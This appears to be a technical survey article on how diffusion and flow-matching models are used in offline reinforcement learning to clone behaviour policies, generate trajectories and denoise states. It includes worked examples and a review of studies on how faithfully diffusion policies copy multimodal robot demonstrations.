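# Diffusion models in reinforcement learning: copying behaviour policies, generating trajectories and denoising states

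## Offline reinforcement learning, diffusion models and the three roles

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a simulated animal learns to make sequences of decisions in an environment. It receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Offline reinforcement learning trains the agent on a fixed record of past interaction, with no new trials, which matters when trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. Diffusion models are generative models, meaning that they produce new samples resembling their training data. They became popular for making images, which they do by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps until a picture remains.

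Since about 2022, researchers have combined offline reinforcement learning with diffusion models. A diffusion model can copy the action choices of whoever produced the recorded data, generate whole trajectories for planning or further training, or recover the true state of the environment from a faulty reading. All three uses share the same denoising method but differ in what they denoise, what information the model receives, and where reward is used.

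### Learning from a fixed record

The *state* sₜ describes the environment at time step t, such as a walking robot's joint angles and velocities. The *action* aₜ is what the agent does there, such as the torques it applies to its joints. The environment then returns a *reward* rₜ and a next state sₜ₊₁. Often the agent has only an *observation*, a partial or noisy reading of the state. A *policy* π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from following it. The quantity to maximise is the expected *return*,

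G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1 (often 0.99), makes later rewards count for less.

Most algorithms also learn a *critic*, a function that estimates future return. The usual one, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the relation that makes it learnable:

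Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + γ E[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)].

Here E is the average over possible next states and the policy's next actions. The right-hand side combines a recorded reward with the critic's estimate one step later, and training moves the left-hand side towards it. An actor-critic algorithm alternates between this update and one that shifts the policy towards actions with high Q.

In offline reinforcement learning, the *dataset* is a fixed collection of transitions (sₜ, aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁), and the *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced its actions. The behaviour policy may be a human operator, a hand-written controller or a half-trained agent, and it is usually not available in explicit form. The simplest way to use the data is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the recorded actions from the recorded states. Cloning ignores reward, so it copies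 the behaviour policy's bad actions as well as its good ones.

A cloned policy's errors also accumulate. Levine and colleagues cite a bound for a policy that errs with probability ε on states like those in the data. Over H time steps, the number of mistakes can grow as H²ε, because one mistake may lead to states that the data never covered, where more mistakes follow. If an expert could label the states that the policy itself reaches, the number would grow only as Hε. With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about one mistake with the expert's labels and about 1,000 without them, which would allow a mistake at every step.

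To do better than the behaviour policy, the new policy must depart from the recorded actions, and it relies on the critic to estimate which departures are improvements. The critic is least reliable for those actions. The update above needs Q at the action that the new policy would take in sₜ₊₁, and if the dataset contains nothing like that action in that state, the network's output is extrapolation. Even if the errors average zero, the policy selects the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates. If ten untried actions are all truly worth 50, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation 5, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 58. The update copies this inflated figure into the estimate for the preceding state, and from there it spreads to earlier states. An online agent would correct the critic after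 trying the action and receiving a lower reward than predicted, but an offline agent can't try the action.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained a standard actor-critic algorithm, without letting it interact with the environment, on data from three sources: the full experience of an agent that had explored with heavy noise, the experience of another agent learning at the same time, and a million transitions from a trained expert. Each time, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, even when the two learned concurrently with the same algorithm and data. Even on the expert's data, the offline agent soon moved to non-expert actions whose value the critic overestimated, and the value estimates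 diverged.

The common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, where the critic has data. Fujimoto and colleagues did this with a generative model of the recorded actions. The model proposes candidates, and the critic ranks only those, after small adjustments. The remedy can be no better than the copy of the behaviour policy, and the standard copy is a Gaussian distribution, which is crude because it has a single peak. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) gives the example of data that contain both a left and a right way around an obstacle. The Gaussian averages the two and gives high probability to actions in between, which may be unsafe. Diffusion models are used mainly because they can represent *multimodal* distributions, which have several separate clusters of good actions for one state.

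### The D4RL datasets and their scores

Most of the early methods report results on a suite of simulated tasks and datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) published in *D4RL*. An algorithm learns from a dataset, the resulting policy runs in the simulator, and its average return becomes a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and 100 matches a reference expert. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives reference returns of −280.18 for the random agent and 12,135.0 for the expert. A return of 6,000 therefore becomes a score of 100 × 6,280.18 / 12,415.18, or about 50.6. An extra 1,000 in return adds about 8 points in HalfCheetah but about 31 in Hopper, whose references are −20.27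 and 3,234.3. In AntMaze the references are 0 and 1, so the score is the percentage of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal.

| Group | Tasks | Data | Reference for a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (Gym-MuJoCo) | Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d move forward | Random policy; half-trained policy ("medium"); everything seen while training up to that level ("medium-replay"); half-trained and expert data in equal parts ("medium-expert") | An agent trained online with the soft actor-critic algorithm |
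| Mazes (Maze2D, AntMaze) | A ball, or a four-legged robot with eight joints, reaches a goal in a small, medium or large maze | Journeys between assorted points, mostly towards goals other than the test goal | Maze2D: the hand-designed controller behind the data; AntMaze: the highest possible score |
| Kitchen (FrankaKitchen) | A robot arm operates a microwave, kettle, light and cabinets | Human demonstrations: "complete", "partial" and "mixed" | An estimate of the highest possible score |
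| Hand (Adroit) | A 24-joint hand hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball | 25 human demonstrations per task; these mixed with a cloned policy's data; expert data | A policy cloned from human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning |

Scores above 100 are possible in the locomotion tasks because the expert there is itself a trained agent. Unlike the locomotion tasks, the maze and kitchen tasks test *stitching*. If one recorded trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, an agent can combine them to travel from A to C. The "mixed" kitchen data, for example, contain no trajectory that completes the whole task. The suite is entirely simulated and, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, does not cover strongly random environments in depth.

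### Adding noise and removing it

Using a diffusion model in reinforcement learning involves two kinds of steps: environment time steps, in which the agent acts and the world changes, and denoising steps, which are computations that do not advance the environment. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) writes denoising steps as superscripts and environment time steps as subscripts. The superscripts on x, α and ε below are therefore labels, not powers.

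The noising process starts from a data sample x⁰, which may be an action, a trajectory or a state. At each step k, from 1 to K, it shrinks the sample slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

xᵏ = √αᵏ · xᵏ⁻¹ + √(1 − αᵏ) · εᵏ,

where αᵏ is a number below 1 that the designer fixes in advance. Because sums of independent Gaussian variables are again Gaussian, a single formula jumps straight from the clean sample to any noise level:

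xᵏ = √ᾱᵏ · x⁰ + √(1 − ᾱᵏ) · ε.

Here ᾱᵏ, the product of the α values up to step k, is the cumulative signal level. The sample is almost clean when ᾱᵏ is near 1 and almost pure noise when it is near 0.

Training is ordinary regression. The procedure takes a sample from the dataset, picks a random step k and a random noise vector ε, forms xᵏ, and adjusts a network ε̂ to predict the noise that went in. The loss is the mean squared error:

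L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xᵏ, k)‖².

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean sample, since rearranging the jump formula turns one estimate into the other. Under squared error, the best prediction of the clean sample is the average of the clean samples that could have led to xᵏ, weighted by how likely each one is given xᵏ.

Sampling runs the process backwards. It starts from pure Gaussian noise xᴷ and, for k = K down to 1, computes

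xᵏ⁻¹ = [xᵏ − (1 − αᵏ) / √(1 − ᾱᵏ) · ε̂(xᵏ, k)] / √αᵏ + σᵏ · z.

The bracket removes a little of the predicted noise. The last term adds a smaller amount of fresh noise z, except at the final step, where it adds none. A common choice for the variance of the added noise, (σᵏ)², is (1 − αᵏ)(1 − ᾱᵏ⁻¹) / (1 − ᾱᵏ).

### A worked example with two actions

Suppose that in one particular state the recorded action is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A network that outputs an action directly, under squared error, learns to output 0. Now let noise bring the cumulative signal level down to 0.5, and suppose the noisy value is 0.3. At this level √ᾱ and √(1 − ᾱ) are both 0.707, so the value 0.3 came either from +0.707 or from −0.707, plus noise with variance 0.5. Bayes' rule gives odds of about 2.34 to 1 in favour of +1, i.e. a probability of 70 per cent. The best single guess at the clean action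 is then 0.70 − 0.30, or, in general form,

tanh(x√ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)) = tanh(0.3 × 0.707 / 0.5) ≈ 0.40.

The action 0.40 never appears in the dataset, so a denoiser that stopped here would make the same error as the Gaussian policy, though a smaller one.

The reverse chain uses this guess only to take one step towards less noise, and at lower noise the same formula becomes much steeper. A noisy value of 0.3 yields a guess of 0.40 at a signal level of 0.5, 0.87 at 0.8, and practically 1 at 0.95. If the next signal level is 0.8, the update equation gives a mean of about 0.36 and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of about 0.39. This noise determines which side of zero the sample falls on. If the result is 0.75, the next guess is 0.998, and the later steps move the sample towards 1. If the result is −0.22, the next guess is −0.75, and the sample will most likely finish at −1.

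Over many runs the chain should also reproduce the right proportions, but this requires small steps. The jump from 0.5 to 0.8 is too large. Starting from the noisy value 0.3, about 80 per cent of samples would end up at +1 instead of the correct 70 per cent, even if every later step were exact. Using fewer denoising steps saves time but causes this kind of distortion.

### Conditioning and guidance

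A model of behaviour has to take the current situation into account. For a single action, the network simply receives the state as an additional input, so that ε̂(aᵏ, k, s) predicts the noise in an action given the state s. Zhu and colleagues describe another option for trajectories. Before each denoising step, the sampler overwrites the first entries of the noisy trajectory with the states the agent has observed, and the rest of the trajectory has to fit them.

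Conditioning on the state produces actions typical of the data, good and bad alike. *Guidance* changes the sampling process so that samples favour some property y, such as a high return. In *classifier guidance* a separate network learns to predict y from noisy samples, since its advice has to be available at every noise level. Each reverse step then shifts the mean μ of the next sample:

μ becomes μ + wΣg, with g = ∇ log p(y | xᵏ).

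Σ is the covariance of the step, g is the direction in which the predicted probability of y rises fastest, and w sets the strength. In reinforcement learning, a predictor of return or a critic usually replaces the classifier. This modular approach lets one diffusion model serve several reward functions, but the gradient comes from a learned function that may be wrong in regions with little data.

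*Classifier-free guidance* needs no separate predictor. The diffusion network itself learns to denoise both with the label y and with a dummy value ∅ in its place, and the sampler blends the two predictions:

guided noise = w · ε̂(xᵏ, y, k) + (1 − w) · ε̂(xᵏ, ∅, k).

With w = 0 the label has no effect, and w = 1 gives plain conditioning. Larger values of w extrapolate past the conditional prediction. In the two-action example, y is a good outcome, which follows +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At the noisy value 0.3 and signal level 0.5, conditioning on y raises the guess from 0.40 to 0.91. With w = 2 the blended guess is 2 × 0.91 − 0.40 = 1.42, which is larger than any action in the dataset. Strong guidance can push a sample outside the data, where critics extrapolate.

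Flow matching is closely related to diffusion but simpler. Training draws a noise vector z, a data sample x and a number u between 0 and 1, forms the point (1 − u)z + ux on the straight line between z and x, and teaches a network to output the velocity x − z at that point. The sampler starts from noise and follows the learned velocity from u = 0 to u = 1 without adding more noise. Nahim and colleagues report that one to five network evaluations often suffice, where diffusion models often need tens or hundreds. However, one evaluation can be too few. In the two-action example, the best velocity at u = 0 points from the noise towards the average action, so a single full-length step lands on 0, and the sampler needs more steps to reach +1 or −1.

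### Three roles for one mechanism

The table lists the three roles. A *diffusion policy* generates the current action or a short sequence of actions, a model of whole trajectories generates a sequence of future steps, and a *state denoiser* estimates the current state.

| Role | What the model denoises | What it conditions on | Where sampling starts | Where reward enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the behaviour policy (diffusion policy) | The current action or a short run of actions | The current state or observation | Pure noise | Nowhere in plain cloning; otherwise through a critic, in the training loss or in the choice among sampled actions |
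| Generating trajectories (diffusion planner or source of training data) | A sequence of states, often with actions and rewards | For planning, the current state and sometimes a target return or goal; for training data, often nothing | Pure noise | For planning, through guidance; for training data, through the rewards in the dataset and the algorithm that later learns from them |
| Recovering the state (state denoiser) | The current state | The last action and earlier state estimates | A real observation, rescaled to fit the noise schedule | Nowhere in the denoiser; only in the separate policy that acts on its estimate |

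Denoising steps and environment time steps combine differently in each role. A diffusion policy runs its full denoising chain every time the agent acts. Zhu and colleagues report that such policies usually take about 15 denoising steps, so an episode of 1,000 time steps requires about 15,000 network evaluations. In a diffusion planner, each denoising step revises the entire trajectory before the agent moves. This is an advantage over models that feed each time step's prediction into the next, because small errors build up in those models. A state denoiser, like a policy, runs once per time step, but it outputs an estimate of the current state instead of an action.

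The third role, denoising states, is the least familiar. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) introduced it, describing earlier diffusion models in offline reinforcement learning as "trajectory generators" and "behavior cloners" and its own as a tool for noise reduction. A generator that starts from pure noise may return any plausible sample, whereas a denoiser starts from a real observation and should stay close to it. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because *DMBP*'s variant for missing sensor readings starts from pure noise and fills in the gaps around the remaining values.

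Surveys divide the field differently. Zhu and colleagues sort methods into planners, policies and data synthesisers, so generating trajectories for planning and generating them for training are separate classes. They count Diffusion Policy, a robot-control method that outputs a short run of actions, as a planner because they regard a multi-step action sequence as a plan. There is a case for instead separating models that generate states from those that generate only actions, because generating states means explicitly predicting how the world will respond, and that prediction can be wrong. A model that generates only actions makes no such explicit prediction, however many actions it outputs.

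*Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a later survey with the same main title, uses six classes: trajectory optimisation, policy learning, imitation, exploration, simulation of the environment, and reward modelling. *Generative Models in Decision Making* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also covers other generative models and names four functions: a controller that proposes actions, a modeler that predicts the environment's dynamics, an evaluator that scores outcomes, and an optimizer that searches for good trajectories.

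None of these three schemes has a separate class for state denoising. Shao and colleagues derive their functions by factorising the probability of a trajectory, given that it is optimal, into the policy, the dynamics and the reward. The policy in that factorisation already receives the true state, so estimating the state from a faulty observation falls outside it.

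## Copying the behaviour policy: how faithful the copy is

A diffusion policy trained only on recorded actions copies the behaviour policy. A faithful copy reproduces the whole distribution of actions, so in each state it takes every action about as often as the behaviour policy would. If the drivers in the data passed an obstacle on the left 70 per cent of the time and on the right 30 per cent, a faithful copy does too. Matching the average recorded action in each state is a much weaker requirement. Performing the task well is different from both. A policy that always passes on the left gets past the obstacle every time, even though it has lost one of the two routes, and a perfect copy performs badly if the driver it copies was clumsy.

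A copy's fidelity is harder to measure than its success rate, which an experimenter can find by running the policy and counting its successes. A dataset of continuous readings rarely contains the same state twice, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour policy would have taken each action in a given state. The early papers on diffusion policies inferred fidelity from success rates, pooled statistics and a few illustrative states. In later, more direct tests, the copies were less faithful than their designers had expected.

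### Why averages and single Gaussians fail

Suppose a steering command of −1 takes a vehicle left of an obstacle, +1 takes it right, and any command between −0.5 and 0.5 causes a collision. The recorded commands scatter around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If half the drivers went left and half went right, a network trained with squared error outputs 0, as in the earlier two-action example, and the vehicle hits the obstacle head-on. If 70 per cent went left, the network outputs −0.4, which still causes a collision. A Gaussian policy fitted to the even split has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so about 38 per cent of its samples fall in the collision range, which contains none of the recorded commands.

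*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) illustrated these failures with a simulated claw machine. The agent sees an image of toys from above and wins if it picks a point on one of them. A policy trained with squared error picks points between the toys. Another common method divides each coordinate into bins and predicts the two coordinates independently. It can represent several peaks but not how the coordinates depend on each other, so with one toy at the bottom left and another at the top right, it picks an empty corner half the time. Clustering the recorded actions and choosing among the cluster centres keeps the coordinates together, but the centres come from the whole dataset and may miss the toys in a particular image. Only the diffusion model reproduced the true distribution accurately.

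### Diffusion behaviour cloning

Pearce and colleagues' Diffusion BC applies the denoising procedure to one action at a time and also takes the observation as input. When the agent acts, one part of the network encodes the current observation once. A lighter part then runs repeatedly to turn a random vector into an action.

A sampler sometimes produces a bad action, and a cloned policy may not recover from it. Pearce and colleagues therefore proposed two variants that change only the sampling. Diffusion-X adds extra denoising steps at the lowest noise level, which moves the sample towards more probable actions. Diffusion-KDE draws many actions, estimates how densely they cluster around each one, and executes the action in the densest region.

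The simulated kitchen test used 566 human demonstrations, nearly all of which complete four tasks, in 25 different sequences. The table gives the results for policies that share one transformer architecture. The state distance is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the policy's visited states would have to move to match the distribution of human states. Coverage is the share of human states that have a policy state nearby.

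| Policy | Episodes with at least four tasks completed | State distance (lower is closer) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69% | 0.397 | 0.42 |
| Diffusion BC | 77% | 0.340 | 0.44 |
| Diffusion-X | 88% | 0.365 | 0.45 |
| Diffusion-KDE | 89% | 0.418 | 0.43 |
| Human data | 98% | 0.223 | 0.56 |

Pearce and colleagues compare their 89 per cent with 44 per cent for Behaviour Transformers, the best earlier method, which combines clustering with a learned correction. But their transformer reached 69 per cent when trained with plain squared error, so more than half of the improvement did not come from diffusion. The gain in fidelity is also modest. One subsample of the human data differs from the rest by 0.223, and Diffusion BC closes about a third of the gap between the squared-error policy and that figure. Diffusion-KDE completes the most tasks but has the largest state distance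 in the table, because it favours common behaviour and drops some of the variety.

Another weakness of the pooled statistics is that they combine states from many episodes, so a policy that always takes the same action in a given state can still score well if slightly different starting positions lead it along different routes.

Classifier-free guidance makes the copy less faithful. Pearce and colleagues used the observation as the label, and as they raised the guidance strength from none to the highest setting, the share of episodes with four completed tasks fell from 63 to 8 per cent. The share that began with the bottom burner rose from 7 to 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for people. Guidance favours actions that are specific to an observation over actions that are common given that observation. This specificity is useful for making a picture fit its caption, but an action that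 is unusually specific to the current camera image may be one that people rarely take.

Diffusion-X was trained on 45,000 recorded steps from one skilled player of the video game Counter-Strike. It scored 24.0, compared with 17.8 for a model trained with squared error and 36.5 for the player. Over runs of 16 actions, about one second of play, its actions were still far from human ones, with a distance to the human distribution of 24.5, compared with 28.1 for the squared-error model and 0.57 for the human baseline. Diffusion-X samples each action separately, and Pearce and colleagues list correlations across time steps among the problems it does not address.

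### Diffusion Policy and action chunks

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) addressed those correlations by generating an *action chunk*, a short run of future actions, in a single denoising process. At each decision, the policy uses the last few observations to denoise a chunk of T_p actions. The robot executes the first T_a actions, and the policy then generates a new chunk from fresh observations. If T_p = 16 and T_a = 8, the robot discards the second half of every chunk. The training loss is the usual one, with the whole chunk in place of a single action.

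Chunks keep the robot on one route. Suppose that left and right are equally good, and that the robot's next eight observations do not reveal which way it has started to move. If the policy samples each action separately, the probability that all eight go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. Otherwise, the robot jitters between the routes. The actions in a chunk come from the same denoising run, so they can all belong to one route. Chunks also help with pauses in the demonstrations. A policy that outputs one action at a time may copy "stay still", receive the same observation and stay still again, while a chunk can include the movement after the pause. However, the robot reacts more slowly with chunks, because it ignores new observations until it has executed the required part of each one. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight actions per chunk worked best in most of their tasks.

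Diffusion Policy trained its model with 100 denoising steps but sampled with 10 to make it fast enough for a robot. Sampling took about 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The model also output target positions instead of velocities, which improved results for diffusion but worsened them for the older methods.

Diffusion Policy reports an average improvement in success of 46.9 per cent over earlier methods across 15 simulated and physical tasks. The main comparison was with LSTM-GMM, a recurrent network that outputs a mixture of Gaussians. In the simulated kitchen, Diffusion Policy completed four tasks in up to 99 per cent of episodes, against 44 per cent for Behaviour Transformers. On Tool-Hang, a simulated assembly task that requires precise insertion, it succeeded 87 per cent of the time with a transformer network, against 31 per cent for LSTM-GMM. With a convolutional network it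 succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, so the choice of network mattered as much on this task as the choice between diffusion and LSTM-GMM.

The physical trials used one or two robot arms, and Chi and colleagues ran 20 trials for most tasks.

| Physical task | Demonstrations | Diffusion Policy | LSTM-GMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block onto a target, then move away | 136 | 95% | 20% |
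| Turn a mug upside down with its handle to the left | 250 | 90% | 0% |
| Pour sauce onto pizza dough | 90 | 79% | 0% |
| Spread the sauce in a spiral | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Use a hand-cranked egg beater (two arms) | 210 | 55% | Not tested |
| Unroll a mat (two arms) | 162 | 75% | Not tested |
| Fold a shirt (two arms) | 284 | 75% | Not tested |

Replanning made the policy robust to some disturbances. When an experimenter moved the T-shaped block during the final adjustments, the robot pushed it back from the opposite side. The two-armed robot recovered less well from its own mistakes. After missing its first grasp of the mat, it sometimes repeated the same movement indefinitely. MIT's course text *Underactuated Robotics* names Diffusion Policy and the Action Chunking Transformer as the two lines of work that convincingly extended learned control to dexterous manipulation in 2023.

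These trials establish that the method works, but they provide little evidence of why, because Diffusion Policy differed from LSTM-GMM in its network, type of command, use of chunks and way of representing several actions. The direct evidence that it preserved several routes was an illustration from one Push-T state, in which samples from Diffusion Policy's best-performing checkpoint approached the block from the left and the right about equally often, while LSTM-GMM favoured one side.

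### Does success depend on the distribution?

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) separated these factors by comparing flow policies with regression policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks and chunks for both. They made the regression policies by fixing a flow network's noise input and flow time at zero and training it to output the recorded chunk directly. The flow policies took nine steps to produce a chunk. They were the only generative policies in the experiments, which therefore did not test diffusion itself.

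Flow and regression policies performed about equally well on most benchmarks, whether the input was object positions, camera images or a three-dimensional point cloud. Flow led by more than 5 per cent on only a handful of tasks, mainly those that demand high precision. On Tool-Hang, averaged over three networks, flow succeeded 78 per cent of the time and regression 58 per cent. On simulated Push-T, which Chi and colleagues had used to illustrate several routes, regression with their convolutional network covered 89 per cent of the target and flow 94 per cent. LSTM-GMM had covered only 61 per cent in the 2023 comparison, so most of the gap reported then evidently came from something other than learning a distribution.

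Pan and colleagues then tested whether the remaining advantage came from the flow policy's ability to represent several routes. At each decision, they drew 64 samples from the policy and executed their average. If the samples fell into left and right clusters, the average would lie between them and the robot would fail. Success on Tool-Hang fell only from 80 to 76 per cent, and the Push-T and kitchen scores each fell by two points. The researchers also plotted samples from states chosen for their ambiguity and found a single cluster in each. At the symmetric position in Push-T, all the samples went to one side.

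This test describes the trained policy, not its training data. If averaging does no harm, the data may have one route per state, or it may have several, of which the policy learned only one.

The next experiment removed any disagreement from the data. Pan and colleagues took a trained flow policy, fixed its starting noise at zero so that it always produced the same action for the same observation, and recorded its successful episodes as a new dataset. Flow still beat regression on Tool-Hang, by 72 to 64 per cent. Pan and colleagues conclude that multimodality can't fully account for the advantage of flow. However, the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so some of the original gap may have come from variation in the human demonstrations, whether separate routes or plain inconsistency. They also allow for some hidden multimodality.

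What accounts for the rest? Their answer is a combination of noise during training and repeated computation with a training target at each step. To isolate it they built the *minimal iterative policy*, which uses two steps and never learns a distribution. With f for the network, o for the observation, a for the recorded chunk and z for Gaussian noise, the training loss is

L = E [ ‖f(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖f(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖² ].

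The network's last input indicates which step it is performing. The first term of the loss is ordinary regression. The second trains the network to recover the correct action from a slightly shrunken and noisy version of it. When the robot acts, the network computes an initial estimate, â₀ = f(o, 0, 0), and then refines it by computing f(o, 0.9â₀, 0.9). Both steps are deterministic.

This policy matched flow across the benchmarks and succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on Tool-Hang. Both the training noise and the two steps were needed for that result, since a version with the noise but only one kind of step reached 54 per cent on Tool-Hang, as did a version with two steps but no noise.

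The minimal policy would fail at the obstacle. If the data contain −1 and +1 equally often for the same observation, its first step outputs 0, and the second step takes that 0 as input and, by symmetry, returns 0 again. The policy can still match flow on these benchmarks, which is good evidence that the benchmarks rarely require a choice between two actions in the same state.

The reason refinement helps is less clear. Prediction error on held-out demonstrations does not explain it. With one network, going from one to nine flow steps raised success on Tool-Hang from 36 to 58 per cent, while the held-out error stayed at about 0.053. Pan and colleagues found that in states slightly off the demonstrated path, flow and the minimal policy produced actions closer to combinations of what experts had done in neighbouring states. They have no mechanism to explain this and describe the link to success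 in precise tasks as a conjecture.

Their kitchen experiment also shows that a policy can vary its behaviour between episodes without having learned several actions for the same observation. Over 1,000 episodes, regression policies completed the tasks in about as many different orders as flow policies did, although regression gives only one action per observation. Small differences between observations sent the robot to the kettle in one episode and the microwave in another. Pan and colleagues attribute the missing modes to sparse data. With few demonstrations and high-dimensional observations, conflicting actions rarely occur at similar observations, so a policy can fit all the demonstrations by switching sharply from one action to another.

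*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) also attributes the problem to the data. The standard pipeline records one action for each observation, and the trained policy memorises that pairing. With dataset size held fixed, policies trained on several actions per observation better captured the variety in the demonstrator's actions.

### Losing a route when the data contain both

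Sparse data can't be the whole explanation. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Diffusion Policy on Push-T data with equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise demonstrations. The block started half a turn from its target, so both directions were equally easy. The raw demonstrations split 43 to 57, so the researchers made the balance exact by filling half of each training batch with demonstrations and the other half with their mirror images.

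They trained ten policies from different random seeds and ran each one 50 times. On average, 97.6 per cent of a policy's runs took its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies never took the other. Different seeds preferred different directions, which rules out a built-in advantage for one of them. Fifty runs can't prove that a policy would never take a direction, because one that took it 5 per cent of the time would still miss it in about 8 per cent of such tests. Even so, these copies were far from the true proportion, which was 50 per cent for each direction.

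To test whether the fault lay in the diffusion method or in the trained network, Zhang and colleagues built an analytical denoiser, which computes the ideal prediction directly from the expert chunks recorded for that observation. With the same sampler and number of denoising steps, it produced both directions about equally often. From 256 random starting points, its outputs were spread over 174 different expert chunks, while those of the trained networks lay near only 2.6 on average. Diffusion can therefore represent both directions in this task, but the networks failed to learn them.

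Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the middle of the denoising process, where the ideal prediction has to switch from one route to the other over a narrow range of inputs, as in the two-action example. They moved the noisy input along the line between the two routes and measured how much the predicted clean chunk changed. At the noise level where the routes begin to separate, the change was 4.29 for the analytical denoiser and 0.24 for the trained network. Because the network's prediction changes so little, the starting noise has almost no influence on the route. A small accidental bias from training then pushes nearly every sample towards the same route, and the robot's movement can amplify that bias.

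They blame the random pairing of actions with noise during training. Take two recorded actions, +1 and −1, and two noise values, 0.4 and −0.7. At a signal level of 0.5, pairing +1 with −0.7 and −1 with 0.4 gives noisy values of 0.21 and −0.42. These are close together, yet the network must map them to opposite actions. Swapping the noise values gives 0.99 and −1.20, which are easy to tell apart.

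The remedy makes that swap systematically. For each training batch, the Hungarian matching algorithm pairs noise vectors with action chunks to minimise the total distance between them. In the example, the total is 0.9 for the better pairing and 3.1 for the worse. Chunks from the same route tend to receive noise from the same region, although the algorithm has no route labels. The network, the form of the loss and the sampler stay the same. Training starts with random pairing and switches to matching once the policy scores at least 60 per cent, provided that every route still appears in its runs. Matching from the start gave a similar balance on Push-T but reduced coverage of the target from 95 to 90 per cent.

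| Task | Share of the rarest route: standard → matched | Success: standard → matched |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4% → 35.0% | 95.2% → 95.4% (target coverage) |
| Stack Blocks | 3.3% → 20.0% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 4.4% → 33.3% | 100% → 97.8% |
| Place Shoe (four routes) | 0% → 16.0% | 100% → 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code (four routes) | 0% → 11.1% | 86.7% → 73.3% |
| Physical humanoid: fruit onto a plate | 0% → 50% | 75% → 60% |
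| Physical humanoid: can into a bin | 0% → 50% | 100% → 90% |

Here a "route" can also be a choice of arm or of the direction in which to place an object. Matching raised the network's response on Push-T from 0.24 to 1.93, which supports the diagnosis, but this is still less than half the analytical value. The simulated copies also remain unbalanced, possibly because the algorithm ignores the observations when it matches noise to actions. Matching leaves the noise in the batch as a whole unchanged, but it may skew the noise paired with a particular observation, while the sampler still draws from the full Gaussian.

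In Rotate QR Code, matching restored the route that the standard policy had dropped, but that route succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, which lowered the overall success rate. The humanoid results come from a single training run per method and task, so they show that the effect can occur on a physical robot but not how large it usually is.

A diffusion policy can sometimes keep more than one route. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), on simulated driving, reports that a basic diffusion policy could express conflicting left and right decisions but drove inconsistently through complex urban areas. It proposes adding a regression branch during training to help the network learn useful visual features, then removing the branch when the car drives. Zhang and colleagues also found that a policy concentrates more on one route as training proceeds. This might help reconcile their result with the two-sided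 Push-T illustration from 2023, since a policy may show both routes at one stage of training and lose one later.

### Replaying the demonstrations

A copy can also be unfaithful in situations that fall between the recorded ones. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that a diffusion policy trained on little data replays the recorded movement that best fits the scene. If a cup stood between two recorded positions, such a policy would repeat one of the recorded movements, whereas a person would reach for the cup where it stood.

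They trained Diffusion Policy on a physical robot arm with 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each of 30 positions. They then compared each new movement with the recorded ones, using the score

S = 1 − (distance to the nearest recorded movement) / (distance between the two nearest recorded movements).

A score of 1 means exact replay, and 0.5 means a movement halfway between two recordings. The scores stayed close to 1. The policy closely followed one of the four neighbouring demonstrations when the cup was between the training positions. When the researchers replaced one camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced a movement from the training set. The score measures only similarity, so a high value does not mean the movement was appropriate.

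If the policy works as a lookup table, an actual table should perform as well. He and colleagues built one, the *Action Lookup Table*. A small network turns the camera images, and optionally the arm's pose, into a short code. The robot then finds the most similar code in the training data and replays the actions stored with it. On the training positions, the table and Diffusion Policy both grasped the cup every time. The table needed about 0.009 seconds per decision and 45.5 megabytes of memory, while Diffusion Policy needed 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes. Chi and colleagues had reported 0.1 seconds for their ten-step sampler, so the speed ratio depends on the settings. The table can also signal when no stored code is similar enough, whereas Diffusion Policy outputs a confident movement even for the cat.

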